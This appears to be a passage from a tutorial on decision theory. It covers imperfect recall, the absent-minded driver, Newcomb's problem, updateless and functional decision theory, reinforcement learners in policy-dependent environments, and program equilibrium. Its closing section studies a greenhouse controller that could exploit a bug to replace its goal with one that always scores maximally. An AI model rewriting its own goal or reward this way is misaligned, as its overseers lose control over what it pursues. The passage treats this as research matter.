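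Coins tossed in advance are enough only if the player never meets the same information set twice in a run. Heymann and colleagues note that Kuhn's definition of a game ruled out such repeats.

Kuhn also proved a converse. If every decision offers at least two actions and every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, then the players have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2026) remark in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks leave out the converse.

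### A mixed strategy that no behaviour strategy matches

Suppose that by evening the jeweller has forgotten where she put the ring, so her rule for the evening can no longer depend on the hiding place. She could still follow any of the three plans in the table, since under each she visits the same place wherever the ring is. But the conversion formula gives a probability of 2/3 for visiting the attic if the ring is there and zero if it isn't, and she doesn't know which to apply.

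The loss can be serious. Suppose a burglar can search one of the two places at midday, and she can look in only one in the evening. She gets the ring back if the burglar searched the wrong place and she looks in the right one. A mixed strategy that gives weight 1/2 to using the attic both times and 1/2 to using the cellar both times succeeds half the time wherever the burglar searches. The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* use the same pair of plans to show that some mixed strategies have no behavioural equivalent. The watchman's single toss would fail in the same way if he forgot each morning where he had stood.

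Suppose she uses a behaviour strategy, hiding the ring in the attic with probability p and looking there with probability q. She succeeds with probability pq if the burglar searches the cellar, and (1 − p)(1 − q) if he searches the attic. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. A burglar who knows p and q can therefore limit her chance of success to at most 1/4.

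This game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. However the burglar randomises, one of the two places is safe at least half the time, and the jeweller can succeed at least that often by both hiding and looking there. She would therefore have to succeed at least half the time in any equilibrium, but whatever behaviour strategy she uses, the burglar can limit her success to at most a quarter of the time. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) gives further examples of games without such an equilibrium, even with two players, opposed interests and two options at each decision.

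To carry out the mixed strategy, a forgetful person would have to remember which plan she had drawn, and she would then know where the ring was. Foo and Schipper therefore call such strategies unplayable without perfect recall. They make more sense for an organisation, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein trace to Isbell's work in 1957. If one employee hides the ring and another fetches it, and the two can't communicate during the day, the owner can toss a coin at dawn and give both the same sealed instruction.

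### One rule for two exits

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who knows less about his position than the forgetful jeweller, who knows that it is evening. Late at night, the driver sits in a bar and plans his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

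They call this condition "absentmindedness", which means that one run can pass through the same information set more than once. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* expresses the difference in terms of decision rules. A forgetful agent, like the jeweller, has a separate rule for each decision, while an absent-minded agent uses one rule for several decisions.

A policy written as a sequence of rules d_1, d_2 and so on assumes that the agent can tell which decision it is making. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have been played, and notes that this excludes absentmindedness. The absent-minded driver doesn't know how many actions have been played, so d_1 and d_2 must be the same rule.

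With one bit of memory to record whether he had passed the first exit, the driver could continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4.

If the driver can't remember whether he has passed the first exit, he has two deterministic policies. He can always leave, which takes him off at the first exit for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1. A mixed strategy that picks the second policy with probability w has an expected payoff of w, which is at most 1. It never gets him home, because he either leaves at the first exit or never leaves.

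A behaviour strategy lets him toss a new coin at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². His expected payoff is

0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so p = 2/3 and the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. He then gets home on 2/9 of his trips, reaches the motel on 4/9 and ends up in the disastrous area on the remaining third. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit gives him 1.25, more than any mixed strategy.

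Randomising can't raise the best expected reward for an agent that remembers, and Isbell showed that the same holds for an agent that forgets but isn't absentminded. Without absentmindedness, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one information set, so the player loses nothing by moving all the probability to a best action. The driver's payoff contains p² because he uses the same rule twice, so it can be highest at a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein give Isbell's argument and add that in any problem with absentmindedness, some choice of payoffs makes a behaviour strategy strictly better than every deterministic one.

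An agent can be absent-minded without a lapse of memory. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every junction but can't work out that he is at the seventeenth. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), the absent-minded party is a negotiator who responds to a series of offers. The equilibrium behaviour is the same if the negotiator knows the date but commits in advance to one stationary behaviour strategy for the whole negotiation. A committee whose members all know the date could therefore act like the driver if it commits to such a strategy.

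### Should he change his mind at an exit?

Everyone in the debate agrees that the best plan the driver can make at the bar is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found a problem that arises when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders the plan.

He first needs a belief about where he is. Over many trips, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so it seems natural to put probability 3/5 on the first exit. Let α stand for this probability. If he now chooses a new probability p of continuing and keeps to it for the rest of the trip, he expects

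α · (4p − 3p²) + (1 − α) · (4 − 3p).

With α = 3/5, his original plan is worth 1.6, but switching to p = 1/3 is worth 1.8. So he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing unexpected, since he was certain to reach an exit.

The conflict is starker if he can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving would be worth 2 on average. But if he concludes that he should leave, he must also accept that he would have left at the first exit. This must therefore be the first exit, so he should continue.

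Suppose the driver looks for a probability p that he would not want to change when he reconsiders it. His belief depends on his policy, because α = 1/(1 + p), and the expression above is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). Both equations hold only at p = 4/9. Calculated at the bar, the expected payoff of this policy is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency, because the calculation wrongly treats the driver as choosing for both exits, when he can control only what he does at the exit he has reached. He also knows that the same reasoning applies at both exits. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given and ask whether he can gain by acting differently at this one.

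Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and so believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first.

- If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an average of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues now from the first exit, he will face the second, where his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second exit, he gets 1. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

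Neither action is better, so he has no reason to deviate from the plan. If he expected to continue with probability q at the other exit, leaving would be worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). These are equal only at q = 2/3; he would rather leave if q were higher and continue if it were lower.

Piccione and Rubinstein had included this approach in their original paper and proved that an optimal policy always passes the test. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they deny that this approach is the only correct one. When the driver reconsiders, he knows that he may soon face an identical situation. They ask why he should treat a change of action now as a one-off that tells him nothing about what he will do in that situation.

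The test can also accept a bad plan. Suppose there is no burglar, and the forgetful jeweller values the ring at 2 if she recovers it from the dry attic and 1 if she recovers it from the damp cellar. She plans to hide it in the cellar and search for it there. Each choice passes the test, because changing only one of them would lose her the ring, but using the attic for both would be better. Aumann and colleagues accept this limit and answer that an absent-minded person can coordinate the decisions only at the planning stage.

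Piccione and Rubinstein also imagine that the driver consults a program at each exit. After each recommendation, he can replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. They suggest that a rational driver with a rational program should always decline. But if the program continues with the optimal probability of 2/3 and the replacement with 1/3, accepting has an expected payoff of 1.8 and declining 1.6, provided he believes that he declined at any earlier exit. Here, accepting at the first exit really does control what he does at the later one.

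The driver's wish to depart from the plan of always declining doesn't show that planning and action conflict. The offer changes the problem, and that plan is no longer optimal at either stage. Accepting at the first exit reduces his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1, while accepting at the second raises it from 2 to 3. Since he reaches the second exit on two thirds of his trips, a small chance of accepting at each exit raises his expected payoff overall. Even when planning at the bar, he would do best to accept with probability 1/4 at each exit, for an expected payoff of 1.375. If he always accepted, he would do so at the first exit and average only 1.

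Other replies remove the conflict by making different assumptions. Halpern supposes that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit. This makes α equal to 1 and the best p equal to 2/3, but Piccione and Rubinstein object that nothing justifies the driver's certainty that he is there. Gilboa (1997) argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that a well-formed decision problem never puts two points of the same run into one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. In their symmetric equilibrium, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one always leaves and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The driver can't achieve this because he can't tell which agent he is.

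*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) separates the story from the model and finds no contradiction in the story itself. Even if a driver cannot tell two exits apart, the theorist does not have to represent them as one information set.

Part of the puzzle concerns only how he values the trip. At the bar it is worth 4/3 to him, but at an exit it is worth 1.6 under the same policy, so he would refuse an offer for it that he had thought fair an hour earlier. The value rises because he is now counting each exit he reaches instead of each trip. Trips that end at the first exit yield nothing and count once, while trips that pass it yield 2 on average and count twice. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that his valuation changes but, like Aumann and colleagues, denies that he has any serious reason to abandon the plan.

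The remaining disagreement is about what the driver chooses at an exit. The plan he made at the bar is stable if he chooses a single action, but not if he chooses a rule for this exit and any later one while his belief about which exit he is at still reflects the old rule. The second calculation is suspect in a trip with no replacement program, because the new rule would also have applied at an earlier exit if he had reasoned the same way there. A driver who always switched to 1/3 would average 1 from the bar, less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

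### Options that a player has never thought of

Besides forgetting things they once knew, players may never have thought of some options at all, which game theorists call "unawareness". Foo and Schipper extend Kuhn's theorem to unaware players, whose picture of the game may omit some actions, including some of their own, and may grow during play.

Half of the theorem still holds for a player who has perfect recall, which now includes never losing awareness of an option, and who is not deluded about the past. Every mixed strategy of such a player has an equivalent behaviour strategy. The conversion formula and the cancellation are the same as before.

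The condition about delusion is new, and the example of an office clerk shows why the theorem needs it. It has never occurred to the clerk that his colleague might lock the office door. The clerk can lock it or leave it unlocked, and if he locks it, he later decides whether to keep the key or hand it in. If his colleague locks the door, the clerk finds it locked and concludes that he must have locked it himself.

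Suppose he draws one of two plans with equal probability. One is to leave the door open, but keep the key if he finds the door locked. The other is to lock the door and hand in the key. When he has locked the door himself, he is following the second plan, so he always hands in the key. When his colleague has locked it, he could be following either plan, so he keeps the key half the time. But he is in the same state of mind in both cases, and a behaviour strategy can assign only one probability of keeping the key to that state.

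The clerk hasn't forgotten anything, so perfect recall doesn't exclude his mistake. Foo and Schipper therefore require that what a player considers possible always includes a simplified version of what has actually happened. This allows a player to miss a detail but not to invent a past action to explain the present.

Kuhn's converse no longer holds in general. In one of Foo and Schipper's examples, a player is unaware of two of her own actions. If she took either, she would discover both but not know which she had taken, which violates perfect recall. But she can't choose an action she hasn't thought of, so this never happens, and every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy. To restore the converse, Foo and Schipper have to assume that no player's awareness changes during a run, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Different players may still be aware of different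 things, but none can discover anything new. Assuming only that awareness never shrinks isn't enough, because the player in the example satisfies that too.

It is also harder to treat a strategy as a plan when players are unaware of some actions, because they can't choose at random, before the game starts, among plans that contain those actions. Foo and Schipper instead treat a strategy as a list of what the player would do in each possible state of mind, and as something that other players have beliefs about, much as Rubinstein interprets the rules for situations that a player's own choices prevent.

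Players in this model can take only actions they are aware of. This excludes a fighter pilot who, in the stress of a dogfight, presses a button he wasn't thinking of and doesn't notice. If the model allowed such slips, he couldn't remember what he had done, and some mixed strategies would again have no behavioural equivalent.

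## Newcomb's problem: environments that respond to the policy itself

When the absent-minded driver reached an exit, it was unclear whether he was choosing one action or a rule for both exits. The same question arises for an agent with perfect memory if something in its environment can work out its rules in advance.

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing two boxes. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has already left, so the agent can no longer affect what the box holds.

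### Adding the policy to the environment

In every environment so far, the probability of the next observation depended only on the history and the latest action. Newcomb's predictor requires a third input:

p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, π).

Once we fix π, this is an ordinary environment again, so each policy still has exactly one trajectory distribution. But changing the policy may now change the environment too. *UDT1.01* (2024), the first of a series of posts on choosing policies in advance, defines such environments in almost the same way. Its formula leaves out the actions because they follow from the observations and a deterministic policy.

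Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability q, and the predictor predicts by drawing one action from the same policy, independently of the agent's draw.

| Predictor's draw | Agent's action | Probability | Payoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | q² | 1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | q(1 − q) | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | q(1 − q) | 0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − q)² | 1,000 |

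The expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), or 1,000 + 999,000q. An agent that always one-boxes gets 1,000,000, one that always two-boxes gets 1,000, and one that tosses a fair coin averages 500,500.

For any fixed q, the opaque box is worth 1,000,000q on average, so two-boxing earns 1,000 more than one-boxing. Yet the best policy never two-boxes. If q rises by 0.01, the agent loses 10 on average by leaving the transparent box behind more often, but it gains 10,000 on average because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. In an ordinary environment only the first kind of effect exists, because a rule can affect the reward only through the actions it produces.

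Many versions of the problem, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, give the predictor a fixed accuracy, such as 99 per cent, at predicting the action itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that an ordinary decision process can represent this version. One-boxing would have an average reward of 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. But this model treats the contents of the box as if they followed from the action, and whether an agent should reason like that is the main point in dispute.

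The gardener's unused rules made no difference in any environment because we assumed that environments respond only to histories and actions. A predictor that responds to her policy itself could pay her for what she would do on Sunday after leaving dry soil alone on Saturday, even though she always waters dry soil on Saturday. *UDT1.01* notes that, for any policy, some environment gives a good outcome to that policy and a terrible one to all others.

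### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent uses the rule that the predictor examined, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an agent can profit from a rule without ever using it. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have handed over the 100 dollars on tails.

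Let r be the probability that the agent's policy assigns to paying when asked, and suppose that on heads Omega draws one action from this rule to decide whether to pay. The expected payoff is

1/2 · (−100r) + 1/2 · 10,000r = 4,950r.

The policy of always paying therefore has an expected value of 4,950 before the coin toss, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. If the coin lands heads, Omega doesn't ask for money, so the agent never applies its rule for being asked. That rule still determines whether the agent receives 10,000. Omega's payment depends directly on the rule, whereas the baker's unused threats affected her rewards only because the cheesemaker might expect her to carry them out.

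If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for the money. The agent loses 100 dollars if it pays and nothing if it refuses, and Omega will never return. An agent that had known about the game earlier could have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if it refused. Nesov rules this out by supposing that the agent first hears of the game after the toss.

LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an entry on the forum where Nesov posted the problem, distinguishes it from Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem benefits in its own situation, while in counterfactual mugging the benefit goes to a version of the agent that saw the coin land heads. This makes counterfactual mugging a harder test for anyone who recommends choosing policies in advance.

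### The case for choosing a policy in advance

Wei Dai proposed such an approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it later became known as "updateless decision theory". He treats the agent as a program that takes its memories and observations as input and returns an action. The world is a larger program that may run the agent's program in several places. The agent returns the same action everywhere the world supplies the same input, including inside Omega's simulation. It should therefore choose the action that makes the whole world program go best on average, using the probabilities it started with, which means paying when Omega asks for 100 dollars.

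The agent never explicitly revises its probabilities, but it can still learn. In one of Wei Dai's examples, the agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders starts at 1/2 and gives 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes' rule would. The agent uses its observations to find the right entry in its policy, but it still evaluates the policy by its scores across every possible run.

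There are two versions of the theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets them out formally. In the first version, the agent receives an input and then looks for the best output for that input. In the second, it compares complete functions from inputs to outputs before receiving anything. It gives each function f the score

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that the world runs in the way E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that run. It then follows the function with the highest score. In our terms, this is a deterministic policy.

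The two versions can give different results when one rule's value depends on another. Suppose Omega shows the agent a red or a green light, and pays only if the agent would give the same answer to both colours, with more for one answer than for the other. The first version checks each choice separately, so it may settle for the policy of always giving the worse answer, because changing the answer to only one colour would lose the payment. The forgetful jeweller's plan to use the damp cellar passes the same kind of check. The second version compares complete functions, so it finds the policy of always giving the better answer.

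Comparing every policy quickly becomes impractical. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, *UDT1.01*'s model has 1,023 histories at which the agent acts, which gives 2^1023 deterministic policies, or roughly 10^308. In an ordinary environment one could work backwards from the last decision, but here the outcome after one history may depend on the policy's rules for all the others. *UDT1.01* concludes that further progress requires restricting the kinds of environment the agent might face.

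### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares reach similar recommendations through "functional decision theory". Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If two calculators both compute 6288 + 1048, their answers match although neither affects the other. An accurate predictor similarly computes the agent's decision before the agent does. When the agent imagines one-boxing, it should therefore imagine that the predictor expected this choice.

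Not every correlation works like this. Suppose smoking is harmless, but people with a certain lesion tend both to enjoy smoking and to develop cancer. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence might give up smoking because smoking would suggest that it has the lesion. An agent following functional decision theory would smoke, since the lesion doesn't compute its decision. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with the example of an agent that considers only what its choices cause and can sign binding contracts early. It would sign a contract to one-box before the predictor made her prediction, but it would have no reason to sign one to give up smoking.

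Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend one-boxing when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Here the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind when it sees two full boxes. An agent that knew about the problem in advance would want to commit itself to leaving the 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent should act as if it had made that commitment, because agents that do so usually find the second box full, while others usually find it empty.

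The theory's recommendation depends on the probability of a wrong prediction, as their example of a blackmailer shows. She has a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent 1,000,000 dollars unless it pays her 1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that, with probability e, she wrongly predicts that an agent that would refuse will pay. A policy of refusing then costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, while a policy of paying costs 1,000. If e is 0.0009, refusing costs 900 on average, so the agent refuses. It does so even after it receives the blackmail letter and knows that refusing this time will cost the full million.

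### Objections to policies chosen in advance

A critic can object that the agent holding the letter is averaging over runs that it knows haven't happened. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the usual view of the transparent boxes, that taking both is rational. He grants that almost everyone who leaves the 1,000 dollars behind ends up with a million, but points out that someone who sees both boxes is guaranteed 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

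Defenders can reply that an agent who reasons this way will rarely see two full boxes. The critic can accept that this is why it would be good to have had such a policy. But it leaves open whether the agent still has a reason to follow the policy after its benefits have either arrived or become impossible.

An agent that chooses its policy in advance must also decide how far in advance to choose. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of 1/2 in Nesov's calculation come from, since an agent facing Omega's request knows that the coin landed tails. A reader of Nesov's post sharpened the problem by inventing No-mega, a being that pays 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, planning to pay Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and planning to refuse is worth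 10,000p. The agent should plan to pay only if p is below about 0.33. Another reader answered that a being that rewards those who would have paid Omega is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. Either way, the right policy depends on what the agent believed before it met anyone.

Functional decision theory faces a further difficulty. If the agent's function in fact returns "one box", it is logically impossible for it to return "both boxes" on the same input, so to compare the two, the agent has to work out what would follow from an impossibility. Wei Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but doesn't specify what it contains. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of how to do this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They regard it as a technical difficulty, because mathematicians already reason about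 claims that may turn out to be contradictory. The difficulty doesn't arise in our small examples because p(o | h, a, π) specifies how the environment would respond to each policy, which an agent in the real world would have to work out for itself.

### The case for choosing the best action now

Causal decision theorists say that a rational agent chooses the action with the best consequences, holding fixed whatever the action can't influence. The opaque box is already either full or empty when the agent chooses, and in both cases two-boxing gives 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing.

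Defenders of two-boxing must then explain why two-boxers end up poorer. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, argued that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. A two-boxer who leaves with 1,000 dollars found the opaque box empty, so she would have got nothing by taking only that box. A one-boxer who leaves with a million could have had 1,001,000 by taking both. The difference in their wealth comes from what was in the box before either of them chose. A predictor could also reward people for always choosing the action that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would take their wealth as evidence that this is a rational way to choose.

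Causal decision theorists can agree that it is worth becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made, if possible. Some, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent may later want to depart from the plan it would earlier have committed to.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor responds to how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they do. They call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and they know of no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival. But they admit that fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose someone punishes everybody who does what a copy of one particular agent would do. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent can never avoid it.

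They have a better argument in "Death in Damascus", where the agent can stay in Damascus or pay 1,000 dollars to flee to Aleppo. Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be and will wait there. Survival is worth 1,000,000 dollars. An agent that holds Death's location fixed finds fleeing better if it expects to stay, and staying better if it expects to flee. Joyce's solution is for the agent to settle on a 50.05 per cent probability of staying, which makes the two options look equally good.

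This agent knows that Death will find it in either city, but it evaluates each city as if it had about an even chance of survival there. If it is offered, for one dollar, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, it declines, because by its own calculation it would gain nothing. Yet using the coin would give it a real 1/2 chance of survival. This argument is stronger than the one from the wealth of one-boxers, because the agent's calculation conflicts with its own beliefs. It doesn't settle whether to pay Omega, since an agent that has seen Omega's coin land tails has no such chance left to gain.

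*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the recommendations of policy-first theories but explaining them as something like cooperation with one's past self. Causal decision theory would still be used to assess what an action achieves, and loyalty to an earlier plan would be a separate consideration. This account may make paying Omega easier to accept, although a person who feels no such loyalty would still refuse.

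Both sides accept that the policy of one-boxing earns more and that, for any given policy, the act of two-boxing earns 1,000 more. In an ordinary environment, an agent that follows an optimal policy can never gain by departing from it at a history it actually reaches, so the standard for policies and the standard for acts rarely conflict. When the environment responds to the policy, an agent can meet one standard and fail the other.

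### What reinforcement learners converge to

Bell and colleagues studied how Q-learning and similar methods, which choose actions by their estimated values, behave when rewards and transitions depend on the policy.

Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with self-driving cars. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers couldn't tell which, careful driving might work better than aggressive driving. If every car of that type always drove carefully, other drivers would learn to cut in front of it, and its journeys would take longer. A game theorist might model these drivers as players who choose the best response to the car's policy, but Bell and colleagues let the environment respond in any way, because people often don't respond rationally. Their policies depend only on the current state, so they cover only a small part of the history-dependent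 policies considered here.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and two boxes, an opaque one worth 10 or nothing and a transparent one worth 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q, so one-boxing averages 10q and two-boxing averages 10q + 5. A learner therefore sees two-boxing do better and chooses it more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, which lowers both averages but leaves the gap at 5. The learner ends up two-boxing for a reward of 5 per round, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

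Bell and colleagues call a policy "strongly ratifiable" if every action it takes has the highest expected value, given that the agent has that policy. Suppose a learner eventually chooses only the actions with the highest estimated values, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. They prove that if the policy does converge, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. Otherwise, the learner would eventually estimate that another action was better, and its policy would move away from that limit.

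The accuracy condition normally requires the learner to keep trying every action. A learner that stops exploring has accurate estimates only for the actions it still takes, so the policy it converges to has to meet a weaker condition, that those actions are equally good. Any deterministic policy meets this condition, so the learner could settle on one-boxing, the better policy, but only because it had stopped trying two-boxing.

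If the environment responds continuously to the policy, meaning that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the response, then a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. In one version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, fleeing carries no penalty, and Death chooses a city at random with the same probabilities as the agent. An agent that stays with probability x earns 20x(1 − x) on average, which reaches its maximum of 5 at x = 1/2. Staying with probability 1/2 is also the only strongly ratifiable policy.

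A common kind of learner chooses the action with the higher estimated value with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, where ε is small. It never mixes evenly, so it can't converge in this problem if it keeps exploring. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent spends half of its rounds in each city. Death knows which city the agent favours in every round, so the agent earns only 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2, per round. As with the watchman's two policies, switching between favourites can produce the same long-run frequencies as even mixing, but here the rewards are very different.

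A "softmax" learner gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates and can mix them in any proportion. Bell and colleagues tested it in a version where an agent caught in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy, which is also the only strongly ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a three-action problem in which the only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each action equally often. Any softmax learner that comes close to this policy moves away from it, and the researchers prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

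In a third example, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each move with the learner's own probabilities, and the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win. In simulations, learners kept switching between moves, and one kind of learner did so in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge, but have not proved it.

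Most of these results concern problems with one state, and Bell and colleagues expect real environments to respond only partly to the policy. Even so, the difficulty in Newcomb's problem comes from the method itself, because the learner compares actions while the reward depends mainly on the policy. Bell and colleagues suggest that learners could instead estimate the value of whole policies, though when they wrote, nobody knew how practical that would be.

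*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up this suggestion for small problems with a single state, including Newcomb-like ones. Roughly speaking, its agent represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. This lets the agent consider how an environment might respond to each policy, but the implementation covers only a finite number of outcomes.

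Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, use environments that can simulate the agent and base observations and rewards on what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only if it takes its own behaviour into account, and that its average score therefore measures self-reflection.

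### Programs that read each other

Newcomb's predictor needs to know only the agent's policy. Other environments also respond to how the agent computes its policy. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea of players who submit programs that can read one another to Howard in 1988. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed the idea formally, starting from von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

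Suppose the baker and the cheesemaker exchange boxes only once, and each submits a program to decide what to send. Program A cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both submit A, both cooperate and earn 3. If the cheesemaker submits anything else, the baker's program defects and the cheesemaker gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without future rounds.

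Tennenholtz extends this result to games with any number of players and finitely many actions. A player's threat value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. For any payoffs that the players could get by randomising independently, there is a program equilibrium that produces them, provided that each player gets at least their threat value. In the bakery game, both threat values are 1. One equilibrium therefore has the baker always cooperate and the cheesemaker cooperate half the time, which gives the baker 1.5 and the cheesemaker 4 on average. Both submit the same program, which sets each player's strategy and punishes any player whose program text differs.

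Another program, B, contains a complete copy of A's text. It cooperates if the other program's text matches this copy and otherwise defects. Given any text as input, A and B choose the same action, so they have the same policy, just as the porter's card and counter did. But their texts differ. When A meets A, both cooperate. When A meets B, B cooperates because A's text matches its copy, while A defects because B's text differs from A's. The player who submitted B therefore gets 0, whereas submitting A would have earned 3. To predict this outcome, we have to know the mechanism as well as the policy.

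Adding even a blank line to A would make it a different text, so two players who both wanted to cooperate could easily fail to. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this kind of reason. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* also notes that a device that checks the identity of the other player's device can't reliably cooperate with different devices that would make the same decisions.

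Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the other program instead of comparing texts, and so treat programs alike if they act alike. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, but a little randomness prevents this. For example, a program could cooperate outright with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulate the other program's response to it and copy that response. Two copies of this program will almost surely stop simulating and cooperate. A program that always defects would earn only 1.2 on average against it. A and B would both defect on seeing the simulating program's text, so it responds identically to them, defecting with probability 0.95.

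## An agent whose decision rules can be rewritten

Some agents can alter the mechanism that determines their actions. For example, a computer program with access to its own files can overwrite them, and an accident can do the same. A single policy may still describe such an agent, even though we would naturally say that its policy has changed. This depends on whether the history determines the change and on what else the cause of the change affects.

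### Actions that name the next policy

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give each action two parts. The first is an ordinary action in the world, and the second names the policy the agent will use at its next decision. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself.

The names could be computer programs, but some policies must lack a name. Histories now contain names, and a policy can respond differently to each one, so there are at least as many policies as sets of names. Any set has more subsets than members, so there are always more policies than names.

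Suppose a greenhouse controller receives a weather forecast each morning. It opens the roof if the forecast is for sun and closes it if for cloud. Sunny and cloudy days are equally common, and the forecast is right on 80 per cent of days. The controller scores 1 if the roof suits the day's weather and 0 otherwise, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Its expected total score is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8.

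The controller then finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that scores 1 every day, whatever happens. It would no longer have any reason to move the roof, and we suppose that it would leave it closed. (Everitt and colleagues tell a similar story about a chess program.)

### Three ways to value the future

Whether the controller makes this change depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges later events by the goal it will have when they happen. An "ignorant" agent judges them by its current goal, but assumes it will always follow its current policy. A "realistic" agent also uses its current goal, but takes into account that its next action will come from the policy it names now.

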